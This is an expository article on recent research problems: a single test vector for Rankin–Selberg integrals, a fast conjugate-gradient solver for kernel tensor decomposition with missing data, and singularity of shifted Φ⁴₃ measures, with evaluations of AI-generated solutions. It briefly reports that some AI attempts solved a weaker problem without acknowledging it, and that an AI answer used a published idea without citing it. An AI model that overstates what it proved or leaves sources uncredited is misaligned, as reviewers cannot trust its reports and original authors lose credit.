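Aletheia produced two answers. The experts whom Feng and colleagues consulted unanimously accepted the first, whose theorem agrees with Blumberg's. They also noted that the question was ambiguous. The second answer used "slice filtration" in an outdated sense, so the reviewers classed it as a misinterpretation and did not check its mathematics further. OpenAI thinks its own attempt is likely correct. *A First Proof Sprint* proved only a narrower version, for spectra restricted to a family of subgroups, and left the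 extension to general indexing systems open.

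## Question 2, Paul Nelson: one test function for a whole family of L-function integrals

Number theorists often study an L-function by writing it as an integral of a product of two functions. A poor choice of the two functions makes the integral zero, which gives no information. Question 2 asks whether one function W on a group of (n + 1) × (n + 1) matrices can give a nonzero integral for every suitable representation π of the group of n × n matrices, after W is shifted by a matrix that depends only on the conductor of π. Nelson proved that it can and computed the value of the integral.

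### L-functions and their size

An L-function is a function of a complex number s built from one factor for each prime. The simplest ones come from Dirichlet characters. A Dirichlet character χ is a function on the integers that repeats with some period N, satisfies χ(ab) = χ(a)χ(b), and is nonzero exactly at the integers that share no factor with N. Its L-function is

L(s, χ) = sum over k ≥ 1 of χ(k)/kˢ = product over primes p of 1/(1 − χ(p)p⁻ˢ).

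The formula holds when the real part of s is greater than 1. The function extends to the rest of the complex plane, sometimes with a pole at s = 1. For N = 1, it is the Riemann zeta function.

Many problems in number theory depend on how large L-functions can be at s = 1/2. Each L-function has a conductor C, which measures its complexity. For a Dirichlet character of period N that does not come from one of smaller period, C is N. A general argument bounds the value at 1/2 by roughly C^(1/4), and the subconvexity problem is to lower the exponent. A bound with exponent 1/6 is called a Weyl bound. *Weyl Bounds for GL_2 × GL_2 Rankin–Selberg L-functions via Short Spectral Moments* (2026) is a recent paper on such bounds.

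Moments are averages of powers of L-functions over a family. Dobrowolski, Jana and Nunes (2026), in *Regularized spectral expansion of a Rankin–Selberg period and moments*, estimate the average of |L|² over representations whose conductor divides a given ideal of norm X. Because no term in the sum is negative, the estimate also bounds each |L|² by about the size of the family, which is Xⁿ⁻¹. The general argument already gives the bound X^(n/2), which is smaller when n > 2. A moment estimate therefore gives subconvexity only if the family is small enough.

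### p-adic numbers, representations and conductors

Question 2 concerns a single prime p. In the p-adic numbers, a number is small if a high power of p divides it, with |p| = 1/p and |p⁻²| = p². Every p-adic number has an expansion in powers of p that may start at a negative power. The numbers without negative powers are the p-adic integers. The units are the p-adic integers with absolute value 1, and their inverses are also p-adic integers. The question allows any non-archimedean local field, a class of fields with the same structure, but the p-adic numbers illustrate the general case.

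Let {x} be the sum of the negative-power terms in the expansion of x, and let ψ(x) = exp(2πi{x}). The function ψ turns addition into multiplication and equals 1 on the integers.

A representation of a group is a vector space on which the group acts by linear maps. GL(n) is the group of invertible n × n matrices. GL(1) is the group of nonzero numbers under multiplication, and each of its irreducible representations is one-dimensional and given by a character χ, which satisfies χ(xy) = χ(x)χ(y). For larger n, most irreducible representations are infinite-dimensional. A Whittaker model describes such a representation as a space of functions V on GL(n), where a matrix h acts by replacing V(g) with V(gh). These functions satisfy V(ug) = ψ(u)V(g) for every u in N, the group of upper triangular matrices with ones on the diagonal. Here ψ(u) means ψ applied to the sum of the entries of u just above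 the diagonal. A representation is generic if it has a Whittaker model.

The conductor of a representation measures how much symmetry its vectors can have. Let K be the group of n × n matrices with integer entries and unit determinant, and let K₁(pᶜ) be the subgroup of matrices whose last row is congruent to (0, …, 0, 1) modulo pᶜ. Hervé Jacquet, Ilya Piatetski-Shapiro and Joseph Shalika showed in 1981 that every generic representation has a nonzero vector fixed by K₁(pᶜ) once c is large enough. The smallest such c is called the conductor exponent. For this c, the fixed vector is unique up to scaling and is called the newvector, or newform. A representation with c = 0 is unramified, and the others are ramified. When n = 1, the representation is a character χ, and c is the smallest exponent for which χ(u), for a unit u, depends only on u modulo pᶜ.

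### The integral and the question

Let Π be a generic representation of GL(n + 1) and π one of GL(n). The local Rankin–Selberg integral is

∫ W(diag(g, 1)) V(g) |det g|^(s − 1/2) dg,

where W belongs to Π, V belongs to π, and diag(g, 1) is g enlarged by a final diagonal entry of 1. The model of Π uses ψ⁻¹ instead of ψ, so the product WV does not change when g is multiplied on the left by an element of N, and one integrates over GL(n) modulo N. *Moments of L-functions via a relative trace formula* (2023) recalls that a global integral of automorphic forms factors into local integrals of this kind, one for each place of the number field.

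If π is unramified, the newvectors of Π and π are an ideal choice because the integral then equals the local factor L(s, Π × π) of the L-function, as *Test Vectors for Nonarchimedean Godement-Jacquet Zeta Integrals* (2019) explains. If π is ramified, taking the newvector of Π as W makes the integral zero for every V. Multiplying g on the right by an element of K does not change the value of this W, so the integral depends only on the average of V over K. That average is fixed by K, and a ramified π has no nonzero vector fixed by K.

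Vectors that avoid this problem are called test vectors. How to choose them is still a research topic. In *Rankin–Selberg integrals of opposite conductor-one newforms*, Liu and Zhang (2026) treat the case where both representations have conductor exponent one. They replace the usual newvectors with variants called opposite newforms and show that the integral is nonzero at s = 1/2.

Let Q be p⁻ᶜ times any unit, so |Q| = pᶜ, and let u_Q be the identity matrix of size n + 1 with Q placed just above the last diagonal entry. The shifted integral has W(diag(g, 1)u_Q) in place of W(diag(g, 1)). Question 2 is whether every Π must contain a single W that works for every generic π, meaning that some V, which may depend on π, makes the shifted integral finite and nonzero for all s.

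A single shift is useful because it connects L-functions with the geometry of automorphic forms. Suppose we shift a fixed automorphic form on the larger group by u_Q and restrict it to the smaller group. The restriction's coefficients are Rankin–Selberg integrals, so the average of its square is a weighted sum of |L|², called a moment. A statement about how evenly the shifted form spreads out then gives a statement about this moment. Question 2 ensures that every π with the given conductor contributes to it.

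### The case n = 1 and Gauss sums

For n = 1, π is a character χ and V is a multiple of it. Multiplying out the matrices gives

diag(y, 1)u_Q = u_{Qy} diag(y, 1),

so the shift multiplies W(diag(y, 1)) by ψ(−Qy). Every generic Π contains a W for which W(diag(y, 1)) is 1 when y is a unit and 0 otherwise. With this W and V = χ, the integral becomes

∫ ψ(−Qy) χ(y) dy

over the units, whose total volume we take to be 1. The variable s has disappeared because |y| = 1.

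If χ is unramified, both factors are 1 and so is the integral. Otherwise the integrand depends only on y modulo pᶜ. If we take Q = p⁻ᶜ, the integral is G divided by the number of units modulo pᶜ, where G is the Gauss sum of χ(u) exp(−2πiu/pᶜ) over these units u.

For example, let p = 5 and c = 1, and let χ(1) = χ(4) = 1 and χ(2) = χ(3) = −1. The four terms of G are complex numbers of absolute value 1 at angles of ±36° and ±72°. They all have positive real part, and they add up to √5. The integral is √5/4, or about 0.56.

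A Fourier transform shows that G is never zero. Set χ to zero at multiples of p, and let f(t) be the sum of χ(u) exp(−2πitu/pᶜ) over u modulo pᶜ. If p divides t, the exponential depends only on u modulo pᶜ⁻¹. Within each class modulo pᶜ⁻¹ the values of χ cancel, because χ has conductor exponent exactly c, so f(t) = 0. If t is a unit, replacing u by u/t shows that f(t) is G divided by χ(t). The transform multiplies the sum of squared absolute values by pᶜ, so |G| = p^(c/2) and G is nonzero. The integral therefore has absolute value |Q|^(−1/2)/(1 − 1/p).

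The size of the shift has to match the conductor. For a ramified χ, a smaller Q gives zero by the argument for multiples of p. A larger Q also gives zero, because ψ(−Qy) then integrates to zero over each class on which χ is constant. For c ≥ 2, there are pᶜ(1 − 1/p)² characters of the units with conductor exponent exactly c, and the integral for each has squared absolute value 1/(pᶜ(1 − 1/p)²). These squares add up to 1, so the function ψ(−Qy) on the units is a combination of exactly these characters, with coefficients of equal absolute value.

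### Earlier results and the work with Jana

The main tool in Nelson's proof dates from 1972, when Roger Godement and Jacquet extended the method of John Tate's 1950 thesis to GL(n). Tate had used Fourier analysis to derive the functional equations of L-functions for GL(1). A paper on newvector theory followed in 1981, and Jacquet published a correction to it in 2012.

The shift for n = 1 has been in use for decades. Peter Sarnak applied it in 1985 to fourth moments of zeta functions attached to Hecke characters, which generalise Dirichlet characters to number fields. In 2010 Philippe Michel and Akshay Venkatesh used it in solving the subconvexity problem for GL(2).

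Booker, Krishnamurthy and Lee proved the closest earlier result for general n in *Test vectors for Rankin-Selberg L-functions* (2019). They start from the two newvectors, whose integral vanishes when π is ramified, and average the newvector on the larger group over many unipotent shifts (shifts by matrices in N). This makes the integral a nonzero multiple of L(s, Π × π). Nelson's result needs only one shift, so a global argument can use one translate of a fixed form rather than a sum of many.

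Nelson has long worked on subconvexity. *Relative Character Asymptotics Beyond Stability for PGL_2 × GL_1* (2026) credits a strategy of Nelson and Venkatesh with many breakthroughs on the problem. He and Jana had earlier studied conductors over the real numbers, where no vector is exactly fixed by a congruence subgroup. *Conductor zeta function for the GL(2) universal family* (2021) describes their observation that approximate invariance can detect the conductor instead.

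Nelson's joint paper with Jana, which is to contain a sharper form of the answer to Question 2, does not appear to be out as of early December 2026. Jana's papers with other co-authors show how such results are used. In *Spectral reciprocity for GL(n) and simultaneous non-vanishing of central L-values* (2021), Jana and Nunes averaged products of two Rankin–Selberg L-functions over representations of PGL(n), which is GL(n) with scalar matrices treated as trivial. They deduced that, under some conditions, both factors are nonzero for certain sequences of representations with growing conductor.

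### The released proof

The solution that Abouzaid and colleagues print names both functions. Nelson defines W on GL(n) by W(diag(g, 1)) = ψ(u)⁻¹ if g = uk with u in N and k in K, and zero if g has no such form. The theory of the Kirillov model, which describes a representation by restricting its Whittaker functions to a smaller group, guarantees that every generic Π contains a W with these values. The calculation for n = 1 then carries over and gives

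∫ ψ(−Qkₙₙ) V(k) dk

over K, where kₙₙ is the last diagonal entry of k. Since |det k| = 1, this doesn't depend on s. What remains is to find a V for which it is nonzero.

Nelson starts from the newvector V₀ of π, scaled so that V₀(1) = 1, and translates it by d_Q = diag(1, …, 1, Q), so that V(g) = V₀(gd_Q). Substituting h = kd_Q turns the integral into the integral of ψ(−hₙₙ)V₀(h) over Kd_Q. The matrices in Kd_Q have integers in the first n − 1 columns, entries of absolute value at most |Q| in the last column, and a determinant of absolute value |Q|.

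The Godement–Jacquet functional equation relates an integral of φ(g)V₀(g) over GL(n) to one of φ̂(g)V₀(g⁻¹), where φ̂ is the Fourier transform of φ on the space of all n × n matrices. Let φ(h) be ψ(−hₙₙ) when the entries of h satisfy the column conditions, and zero otherwise. The Fourier transform turns the wide range allowed in the last column into a narrow range for the last row, and the oscillating factor ψ(−hₙₙ) moves the centre of that range from 0 to (0, …, 0, 1). So φ̂ equals |Q|ⁿ on integer matrices whose last row is congruent to (0, …, 0, 1) modulo pᶜ, and zero elsewhere. The matrices of this form whose determinant is a unit make up K₁(pᶜ), the group that fixes V₀.

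The functional equation also includes matrices with other determinants and two L-factors that may have poles. Nelson removes both by inserting a weight β(det g), chosen so that its Mellin transform (the multiplicative version of the Fourier transform) cancels the L-factors. On the φ side, every determinant has absolute value at most |Q|, and β vanishes below |Q|. On the φ̂ side, every determinant has absolute value at most 1, and the transformed weight vanishes below 1. This leaves only Kd_Q on the φ side and K₁(pᶜ) on the φ̂ side.

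Since V₀ is constant on K₁(pᶜ), the equation reduces to

ε |Q|^(n/2) × (the integral) = |Q|ⁿ × (the volume of K₁(pᶜ)),

where ε is a nonzero constant from the functional equation. The integral is therefore a constant times |Q|^(−n/2). If π is unitary, ε has absolute value 1. For ramified π, the index of K₁(pᶜ) in K is the number of possible last rows modulo pᶜ, which is |Q|ⁿ(1 − p⁻ⁿ), so the integral has absolute value |Q|^(−n/2)/(1 − p⁻ⁿ). For n = 1 this is the size of the normalised Gauss sum.

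The released solution states its key identity only for unitary π, although the question also allows non-unitary π. The identity extends easily to that case. Both sides are integrals over compact sets, and the choice of β removes all poles, so one can move the contour of integration in s between the regions where the two sides of the functional equation converge.

### Why W must not depend on π

The problem is easy if W may depend on π. One can take any V with V(1) ≠ 0 and a subgroup U of K so small that V(g) and ψ(−Qgₙₙ) are constant on it. A function W concentrated on U then gives a nonzero constant times the volume of U. This was well known. However, U has to shrink as the conductor of π grows, so the method doesn't produce a single W for all π.

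Some attempts in the organisers' test made this mistake, and only some of those acknowledged that they had solved a weaker problem. The best attempt, by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, avoided it. The model found a suitable W and reduced the question to the same integral over K as Nelson did. It then tried to choose V so that the integrand is constant wherever it is nonzero, which would make the integral obviously nonzero.

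No such choice works in general. For n = 1, V must be a multiple of χ, and the integrand of a Gauss sum typically varies, as in the example with p = 5. For larger n, scalar matrices cause the same problem. If z is a unit, V(zg) equals V(g) times a number of absolute value 1, so V cannot be nonzero at g and vanish at zg. ChatGPT had relied on a "standard Howe-vector existence result" under which V would vanish outside a small set. Nelson points out that this contradicts how V behaves under scalars.

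The attempt by OpenAI's internal model, in *First Proof?*, contains a similar claim. The attempt handles n = 1 correctly, using the Fourier argument for Gauss sums. For larger n and ramified π, the claim is that some V equals 1 on matrices satisfying certain congruences and 0 on the other matrices in the relevant part of K. If p is odd, multiplying a matrix that satisfies the congruences by −1 breaks one of them, because an entry that should be 1 modulo pᶜ becomes −1. V would then have to be 0 at the new matrix, but multiplying by −1 cannot change V's absolute value. OpenAI at first thought the attempt was likely correct, but withdrew that assessment after reading Nelson's comments and further analysis by other mathematicians.

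*A First Proof Sprint* also answers yes, with "medium-high" confidence, but it chooses the newvector of Π as W. This choice fails for many Π. If π is unramified, Q is a unit and the shift leaves the newvector unchanged. For every V, the integral is then a multiple of L(s, Π × π). This L-function often has poles, and when it does, the integral is either zero or infinite at some s.

### Aletheia's proof by contradiction

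Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia solved the problem on both of its base models. The proof that Feng and colleagues print uses the same W as Nelson but replaces the functional equation with finite Fourier analysis. Suppose π is ramified and the integral over K is zero for every translate of the newvector V₀ by an element of K. For each row vector η modulo pᶜ, let H(η) be the integral of V₀ over the matrices in K whose last row is congruent to η. Then the Fourier transform of H vanishes at every vector with at least one unit entry. It can be nonzero only at vectors divisible by p, so adding a multiple of pᶜ⁻¹ to η does not change H(η).

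At η = (0, …, 0, 1), H is the volume of K₁(pᶜ), which is positive. The sum of H over the pⁿ vectors that differ from this one by multiples of pᶜ⁻¹ is therefore positive. But this sum equals the integral of V₀ over the larger group K₁(pᶜ⁻¹), which is the value at the identity of a vector fixed by K₁(pᶜ⁻¹). Since π has conductor exponent c, it has no nonzero vector fixed by this group, so the sum is also zero. This contradiction shows that some translate of V₀ works.

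For n = 1 this is essentially the proof that a Gauss sum is nonzero. The argument is shorter than Nelson's proof and applies directly to nonunitary π, but it does not identify the translate or give the size of the integral. Every expert Feng and colleagues consulted accepted both of Aletheia's solutions, and the paper calls the printed one flawless apart from two citations that need precise statement numbers.

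## Question 10, Tamara Kolda: a fast solver for tensor decomposition with missing data

A common way to find patterns in a large table of measurements is to solve a big system of linear equations repeatedly. Question 10 asks for an algorithm that does this quickly when most of the measurements are missing. Kolda and Johannes Brust of Arizona State University had a solution. The best AI answer in the organisers' test was faster than theirs, and they used its main ideas in their paper.

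### Sums of simple products

The canonical polyadic (CP) decomposition approximates each entry of a tensor by a sum of r products, each with one factor per index:

tᵢⱼₖ ≈ aᵢ₁bⱼ₁cₖ₁ + … + aᵢᵣbⱼᵣcₖᵣ.

The numbers on the right fill three factor matrices A, B and C, one for each index, with r columns each.

*Fast and Accurate CP-HIFI Tensor Decompositions* (Brust and Kolda, 2026) uses a simulation of a fluid flowing past an obstacle and forming vortices behind it. The data give one value at each point of a 199 × 449 grid at 151 times, or about 13.5 million entries. With r = 25, the factor matrices contain only 25 × (199 + 449 + 151) = 19,975 numbers. Each of the 25 products combines a pattern across the grid, a pattern along it and a curve showing how the strength of the combination changes over time.

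Finding all three matrices at once is difficult, but if we fix B and C, the approximation is linear in A, so finding the best A is an ordinary least-squares problem. Alternating optimisation solves for A, B and C in turn and repeats this until the error stops falling. The result can depend on the starting guess, so Brust and Kolda ran each of their solvers from three different guesses.

### Missing entries and irregular times

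If some entries are missing, the method measures the error only at the observed entries. This can fail when the measurements come at irregular times, because every new time adds a slice to the tensor, and most of that slice may be empty.

Larsen, Kolda and colleagues (2024), in *Tensor Decomposition Meets RKHS*, demonstrated the problem with 12 artificial signals, arranged in a 4 × 3 table, whose true decomposition has three products. When they sampled all the signals at the same 12 times, the ordinary CP decomposition came close to the true one. They then added one sample of one signal at another time. The row of C for that time has three unknowns but only one observation, and the recovered time curves showed a spurious jump there. When they gave each of the 12 signals one extra sample, at a different time for each, the curves became even worse.

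They solve this by treating time as continuous. The columns of C become smooth functions, so measurements at nearby times help determine each value. They call the method CP-HIFI, for "hybrid infinite and finite", because a function is like a vector with infinitely many entries. In a last experiment, each signal had 12 samples at irregular times, for a total of 144 samples at 60 different times. The ordinary decomposition was poor, but CP-HIFI matched the true curves about as well as in any of the experiments.

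### Curves built from a kernel

CP-HIFI chooses its functions from a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. A kernel is a symmetric function K(x, y) whose values at any finite set of points form a positive semidefinite matrix. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − y)²/(2c²)), which for a fixed y is a bump of width about c centred at y. The space consists of weighted sums of such bumps and their limits. It is called "reproducing" because the inner product of a function f with the bump centred at x is f(x).

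To fit a curve to measurements y₁, …, yₙ at times x₁, …, xₙ, one minimises the sum of the squared errors plus λ‖f‖². For the Gaussian kernel, the norm ‖f‖ is large when f oscillates rapidly, so a larger λ gives a smoother curve. There are infinitely many functions to choose from, but the representer theorem says that the best one is a weighted sum of the n bumps centred at the measurement times. The weights are

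w = (K + λI)⁻¹y,

where K is now the n × n matrix of kernel values at those times. For a single measurement y and λ = 0.1, the Gaussian kernel gives the weight y/1.1, so the curve is a bump of height about 0.91y.

In CP-HIFI, each column of C is a weighted sum of these bumps. At the sample times, C = KW, where K is fixed and W is an unknown n × r matrix of weights. Earlier papers, including one by Kolda with Runshi Tang and Anru Zhang, had used this idea for tensors with three indices, one of them continuous, and applied it to microbiome data. Larsen and colleagues extended it to any number of indices, any of which can be continuous. Brust and Kolda refer to *Tensor Decompositions for Data Science*, a 2025 textbook by Grey Ballard and Kolda, for the standard theory, including CP decompositions of incomplete tensors.

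### The slowest step

Question 10 is about solving for W when the other factor matrices are fixed and entries are missing. Larsen and colleagues had identified this step as the main bottleneck. For an ordinary index, the least-squares problem splits into a small problem for each row of the factor matrix. With a kernel, each weight affects the curve at many time points, so the solver has to find all nr weights together.

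Suppose an observed entry has time index i and other indices i′ and j. Let z be the list of the r products of its fixed factors, aᵢ′₁bⱼ₁, …, aᵢ′ᵣbⱼᵣ, and let k be row i of K. The model's value for this entry is kWz, which is linear in the entries of W. The coefficients are the products of each entry of z with each entry of k, which form the Kronecker product z ⊗ k. Stacking these products as rows for all q observed entries gives a matrix F with q rows and nr columns.

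Setting the derivative of the error plus the smoothness penalty to zero gives

[FᵀF + λ(I ⊗ K)] vec(W) = vec(KB).

Here I is the r × r identity matrix, vec stacks the columns of a matrix into one long vector, and row i of B is the sum of the observed values with time index i, each multiplied by its z. In the question, F = Sᵀ(Z ⊗ K), where Z contains the list z for every combination of the other indices and Sᵀ selects the rows for observed entries.

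The system has nr equations in nr unknowns. For the vortex data with r = 25, solving for the index of size 449 involves 11,225 unknowns and a matrix with 126 million entries. The full product Z ⊗ K is even larger, with a row for each of the tensor's 13.5 million entries, observed or not. The question therefore rules out any computation of order N, the total number of entries.

A direct solution takes about qn²r² operations to form FᵀF and n³r³ to solve the system. The task is to solve it faster with the conjugate gradient method.

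### Conjugate gradients

The conjugate gradient method solves Ax = b when A is symmetric and has only positive eigenvalues. The solution is the lowest point of the bowl-shaped function ½xᵀAx − bᵀx. The method starts from a guess, then repeatedly picks a direction and moves to the lowest point along it. Each new direction p satisfies pᵀAp′ = 0 for every earlier direction p′, so later steps never undo the progress of earlier ones.

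With m unknowns and exact arithmetic, the method finishes in at most m steps. It often gets close enough much sooner, especially when the eigenvalues of A form a few tight clusters. Each step uses A only to multiply one vector, so we don't need to write out A if we can calculate that product another way.

A preconditioner is a matrix that resembles A but is easy to invert. Multiplying the system by the preconditioner's inverse brings the eigenvalues closer together and reduces the number of steps. For example, if A is diagonal with entries 1 and 100, the method generally takes two steps. Dividing each equation by its diagonal entry turns A into the identity, so the method needs only one step.

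### The released solution

The solution by Brust and Kolda that Abouzaid and colleagues print begins with a change of basis. It writes K as UDUᵀ, where the columns of U are eigenvectors of K and D is the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues, and it solves for UᵀW instead of W. This turns the penalty term λ(I ⊗ K) into the diagonal matrix λ(I ⊗ D). The solution also adds a small multiple of the identity, because the system's matrix may have zero eigenvalues. (It calls the original matrix "indefinite", but the matrix has no negative eigenvalues, and the later paper correctly calls it positive semidefinite.)

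The preconditioner is the diagonal of the new matrix. It reproduces the penalty exactly and approximates only the part that comes from the data.

Multiplying a vector by FᵀF takes two passes over the observed entries, without forming F. With the vector written as an n × r matrix X, the forward pass in the original basis computes kXz for each observed entry. The backward pass multiplies each z ⊗ k by its entry's kXz and sums the results. In the new basis, the rows of UD replace those of K. Each pass takes about qnr operations. The text beside the forward-pass lemma gives only q(r + n), but multiplying q rows of length n by an n × r matrix takes qnr multiplications, the count used in the solution's complexity table.

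For n = 100, r = 10 and q = 10,000, the leading terms for the direct method add up to about 11 billion operations. With 50 iterations, the table's formula for the released solution gives about 0.6 billion. This includes 0.1 billion for setting up the preconditioner, which is an overestimate. The lemma for the diagonal reduces that setup to multiplying an n × q matrix by a q × r matrix, which takes only qnr operations, or 0.01 billion.

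### How the AI answer was faster

Kolda judged the best AI answer correct and better than the released solution. She said its main insight was obvious in hindsight, but she had not seen it herself.

Many observed entries share the same row of K. In the example, 10,000 entries use only 100 different rows, so the released solution multiplies each row by X about 100 times. Computing KX once takes less work, with n²r multiplications. The value kXz for an observed entry is then the product of a row of KX with z, which takes r multiplications, or qr for all the entries.

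The backward pass works the same way in reverse. For each time index i, one adds up the lists z of the observed entries with that index, each multiplied by its entry's number from the forward pass. This takes qr operations and gives an n × r matrix. Multiplying that matrix by K takes another n²r operations. The result is exactly the same as before. In matrix terms, the trick is to write Z ⊗ K as (Z ⊗ I)(I ⊗ K) and apply the kernel before selecting the observed entries.

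Each product now takes about n²r + qr operations, which is 200,000 in the example instead of 10 million. For the vortex data, with q = 50,000, n = 449 and r = 25, the number of operations falls from 561 million to 6.3 million. The released solution could have used the same trick and kept its change of basis, since UD also has only n different rows.

The AI answer cited no source for the idea. Kolda searched for "subsampled kronecker product matvec" and found it in a 2016 preprint by Antti Airola and Tapio Pahikkala on kernel methods in machine learning. Pahikkala had treated a system of almost the same form in 2014. Kolda was not sure that the preprint was the model's only source, and the model may have derived the trick itself, since the derivation takes only a few lines. She wrote that she planned to borrow from the answer and hoped to credit the ideas better than it had.

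### The paper that followed

Brust and Kolda posted their paper in March 2026 and submitted it for publication that spring. They use the product that takes less computation, credit Airola and Pahikkala, and say they learned of the approach through the AI answers.

The paper also takes its preconditioner from the AI answers, several of which proposed similar ones. If a fraction γ = q/N of the entries is known, the preconditioner replaces FᵀF with γ(V ⊗ K²), where V = ZᵀZ is an r × r matrix. This is the average value of FᵀF if each entry is observed with probability γ. Computing V does not require the huge matrix Z, because V is the entrywise product of the small matrices AᵀA and BᵀB.

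The eigenvectors of V and K make this preconditioner diagonal, so applying its inverse takes only about n²r + nr² operations. Unlike the released solution's preconditioner, it keeps an approximation of the off-diagonal part of FᵀF. It should work less well when the missing entries are concentrated in one place, for example because a sensor failed halfway through. The method would still converge to the right solution but would probably need more steps.

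| Method | Leading terms for 50 iterations | Operations for n = 100, r = 10, q = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct solution | qn²r² + n³r³ | 11 billion |
| Released solution | qn² + qr² + 50qnr | 0.6 billion |
| Brust and Kolda's paper | 50(qr + nr² + n²r) | 0.01 billion |

The table assumes the same number of iterations for both iterative methods, although their different preconditioners would probably lead to different numbers in practice.

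If no entries are missing, conjugate gradients is unnecessary because the eigenvectors of V and K split the system into nr separate equations with one unknown each. Larsen and colleagues had used a direct solution that takes n³r³ operations in this case too. The new method ran up to 200 times faster on the vortex data.

To test the method on incomplete data, Brust and Kolda kept 50,000 random entries of the vortex tensor, or 0.37 percent. With r = 25, the new method was more than 253 times faster than the direct solver from 2024, and its reconstruction of one moment of the flow looked similar. The largest speedup in the paper is about 500 times. These speedups come from both the switch to conjugate gradients and the AI's improvements, so they do not show how much the AI contributed. The random sampling also suits the preconditioner, which assumes that the observed entries are spread evenly.

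The method still has to compute the eigenvectors of K once, which takes about n³ operations. Brust and Kolda suggest randomised methods when n is too large for this. They leave open how to keep the factors nonnegative, which one would usually want for data such as video.

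## Question 1, Martin Hairer: shifting a random field from quantum theory

The Φ⁴₃ measure is a probability measure on random fields in three dimensions. It comes from quantum field theory, where it describes interacting particles of a single kind. Question 1 is whether adding a fixed smooth function ψ to such a field changes which events have probability zero. Hairer and Jacopo Peroni proved that it does. For every ψ that is not zero everywhere, some event has probability one for the original field and zero for the shifted field.

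Shifting a field in this sense changes its values rather than its position in space. In *A PDE construction of the Euclidean Φ⁴₃ quantum field theory* (2018), Massimiliano Gubinelli and Martina Hofmanová constructed Φ⁴₃ measures on all of space, and these measures do not change when the field is moved through space.

### Equivalent and singular measures

Two probability measures are equivalent if they have the same events of probability zero. They are mutually singular if some event has probability one under the first and zero under the second. For example, a normal distribution with variance 1 is equivalent to the same distribution shifted by 1, because both have positive density everywhere. The uniform distribution on [0, 1] and its shift by 2 are mutually singular, because their values lie in the separate intervals [0, 1] and [2, 3]. Shifting the uniform distribution by 1/2 gives a measure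 that is neither equivalent to the original nor singular to it.

Shifting infinitely many normal variables can make their joint distribution singular to the original. Let x₁, x₂, … be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and add a fixed number aₙ to each xₙ. By a theorem of Robert Cameron and William Martin, the distribution of the shifted sequence is equivalent to the original if the sum of aₙ² is finite, and singular to it otherwise. Adding 1/n to each xₙ therefore gives an equivalent distribution, but adding 1/√n gives a singular one, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite.

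A simple test for the shift by 1/√n is to sum xₙ/√n over all n up to N. Without the shift, this sum has variance about log N, so its typical size is √(log N). The shift adds about log N. Divided by (log N)^(3/4), the sum tends to zero for the original sequence and to infinity for the shifted one. The proof for Question 1 uses a test of the same kind.

### The free field has no values at points

Question 1 is set on a torus, which is a cube with opposite faces glued together. A field on the torus is a sum of waves, one for each vector k of integers. In the Gaussian free field, which describes particles that do not interact, the coefficients of these waves are independent normal variables. Up to constants, the coefficient of wave k has variance 1/(1 + |k|²).

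The variance of the field at a point is the sum of all these variances. In dimension d, the number of vectors k of length about r grows like rᵈ⁻¹. The waves with |k| ≤ N therefore contribute a bounded amount in dimension 1, about log N in dimension 2 and about N in dimension 3. So in dimensions 2 and 3 the variance at a point is infinite, and the field has no value at individual points. Only its averages against smooth functions make sense. Mathematicians call such an object a distribution, meaning a generalised function, not a probability distribution.

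For the free field, the answer to Question 1 would be yes. Dividing each of the field's coefficients by its standard deviation gives the sequence x₁, x₂, … above, and the sum of the aₙ² becomes the sum of (1 + |k|²)|ψₖ|², where ψₖ is the coefficient of ψ. This sum is finite as long as ψ and its gradient are square-integrable, as they are when ψ is smooth.

### Subtracting infinite constants

To make the particles interact, physicists multiply the probability of each field Φ by exp(−¼∫Φ⁴), which makes large values less likely. But the fourth power of a distribution is not defined. Renormalisation deals with this by first keeping only the waves with |k| ≤ N, which gives a smooth field Φ_N. The mean of Φ_N² under the free field is a constant c₁ that grows with N. As N grows, Φ_N² has no limit, but Φ_N² − c₁ converges to a random distribution.

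The Φ⁴ measure uses the same idea. Its formal density is

exp(−∫(½|∇Φ|² + ¼Φ⁴ − ½CΦ²)),

where C is a constant that grows with N. In dimension 2, C = 3c₁ is enough to obtain a limit. In dimension 3, the interaction produces a further divergence, and C has to be 3c₁ − 9c₂, where c₁ grows like N and c₂ only like log N. The limit is the Φ⁴₃ measure, called μ from here on. In dimension 4 and above, the limits turn out to be Gaussian, so this construction gives no interacting theory.

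### From Glimm to regularity structures

The vectors in a quantum theory's Hilbert space represent the theory's possible states. In dimension 2 and finite volume, one can naturally identify the Hilbert space of the Φ⁴ theory with that of the free theory. James Glimm observed in 1968 that this is not possible in dimension 3. Abouzaid and colleagues explain in the released solution that, in terms of probability, the Φ⁴ measure is equivalent to the free-field measure in dimension 2 but singular with respect to it in dimension 3.

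Glimm, Arthur Jaffe and Joel Feldman brought the divergent terms under control by 1974 using Feynman diagrams. *Perturbation theory for the Φ⁴₃ model* (2023) lists at least five later approaches, including the renormalisation group and Hopf algebras. In 1981, Giorgio Parisi and Yong-Shi Wu proposed obtaining such measures from a random evolution that has the desired measure as its equilibrium. For Φ⁴₃, the equation of this evolution is

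∂ₜΦ = ΔΦ − λΦ³ + ∞·Φ + ξ,

as *On the parabolic Φ⁴₃ model for the harmonic oscillator II* (2026) writes it. Here λ is the strength of the interaction, ξ is white noise, which acts independently at every point and time, and "∞·Φ" stands for renormalisation. That paper studies a variant in which a harmonic oscillator replaces the Laplacian Δ, and proves that the equilibrium is unique if λ is small.

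In dimension 3 the equation had no precise meaning until 2014, when Hairer published his theory of regularity structures. A smooth function looks like a polynomial near each point. To describe the solution locally, the theory replaces these polynomials with explicit random fields built from the noise, so only products of these known fields need to be renormalised. *Regularity structures and the dynamical Φ⁴₃ model* (Hairer, 2015) also sketches how the equation arises as a limit of several classes of smooth models.

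Several recent papers study singularity directly. *The Φ⁴₃ measure via Girsanov's theorem*, by Nikolay Barashkov and Gubinelli, includes a self-contained proof that μ is singular to the free field, and shows that μ has a density with respect to a randomly shifted free field. Hairer, Kusuoka and Nagoji give a general condition for singularity in *Singularity of solutions to singular SPDEs* (2024), which builds on notes Hairer wrote in 2017. In *Energy field of critical Ising model and examples of singular fields in QFT* (2025), Garban and Kupiainen prove singularity for a simplified, hierarchical version of Φ⁴₃.

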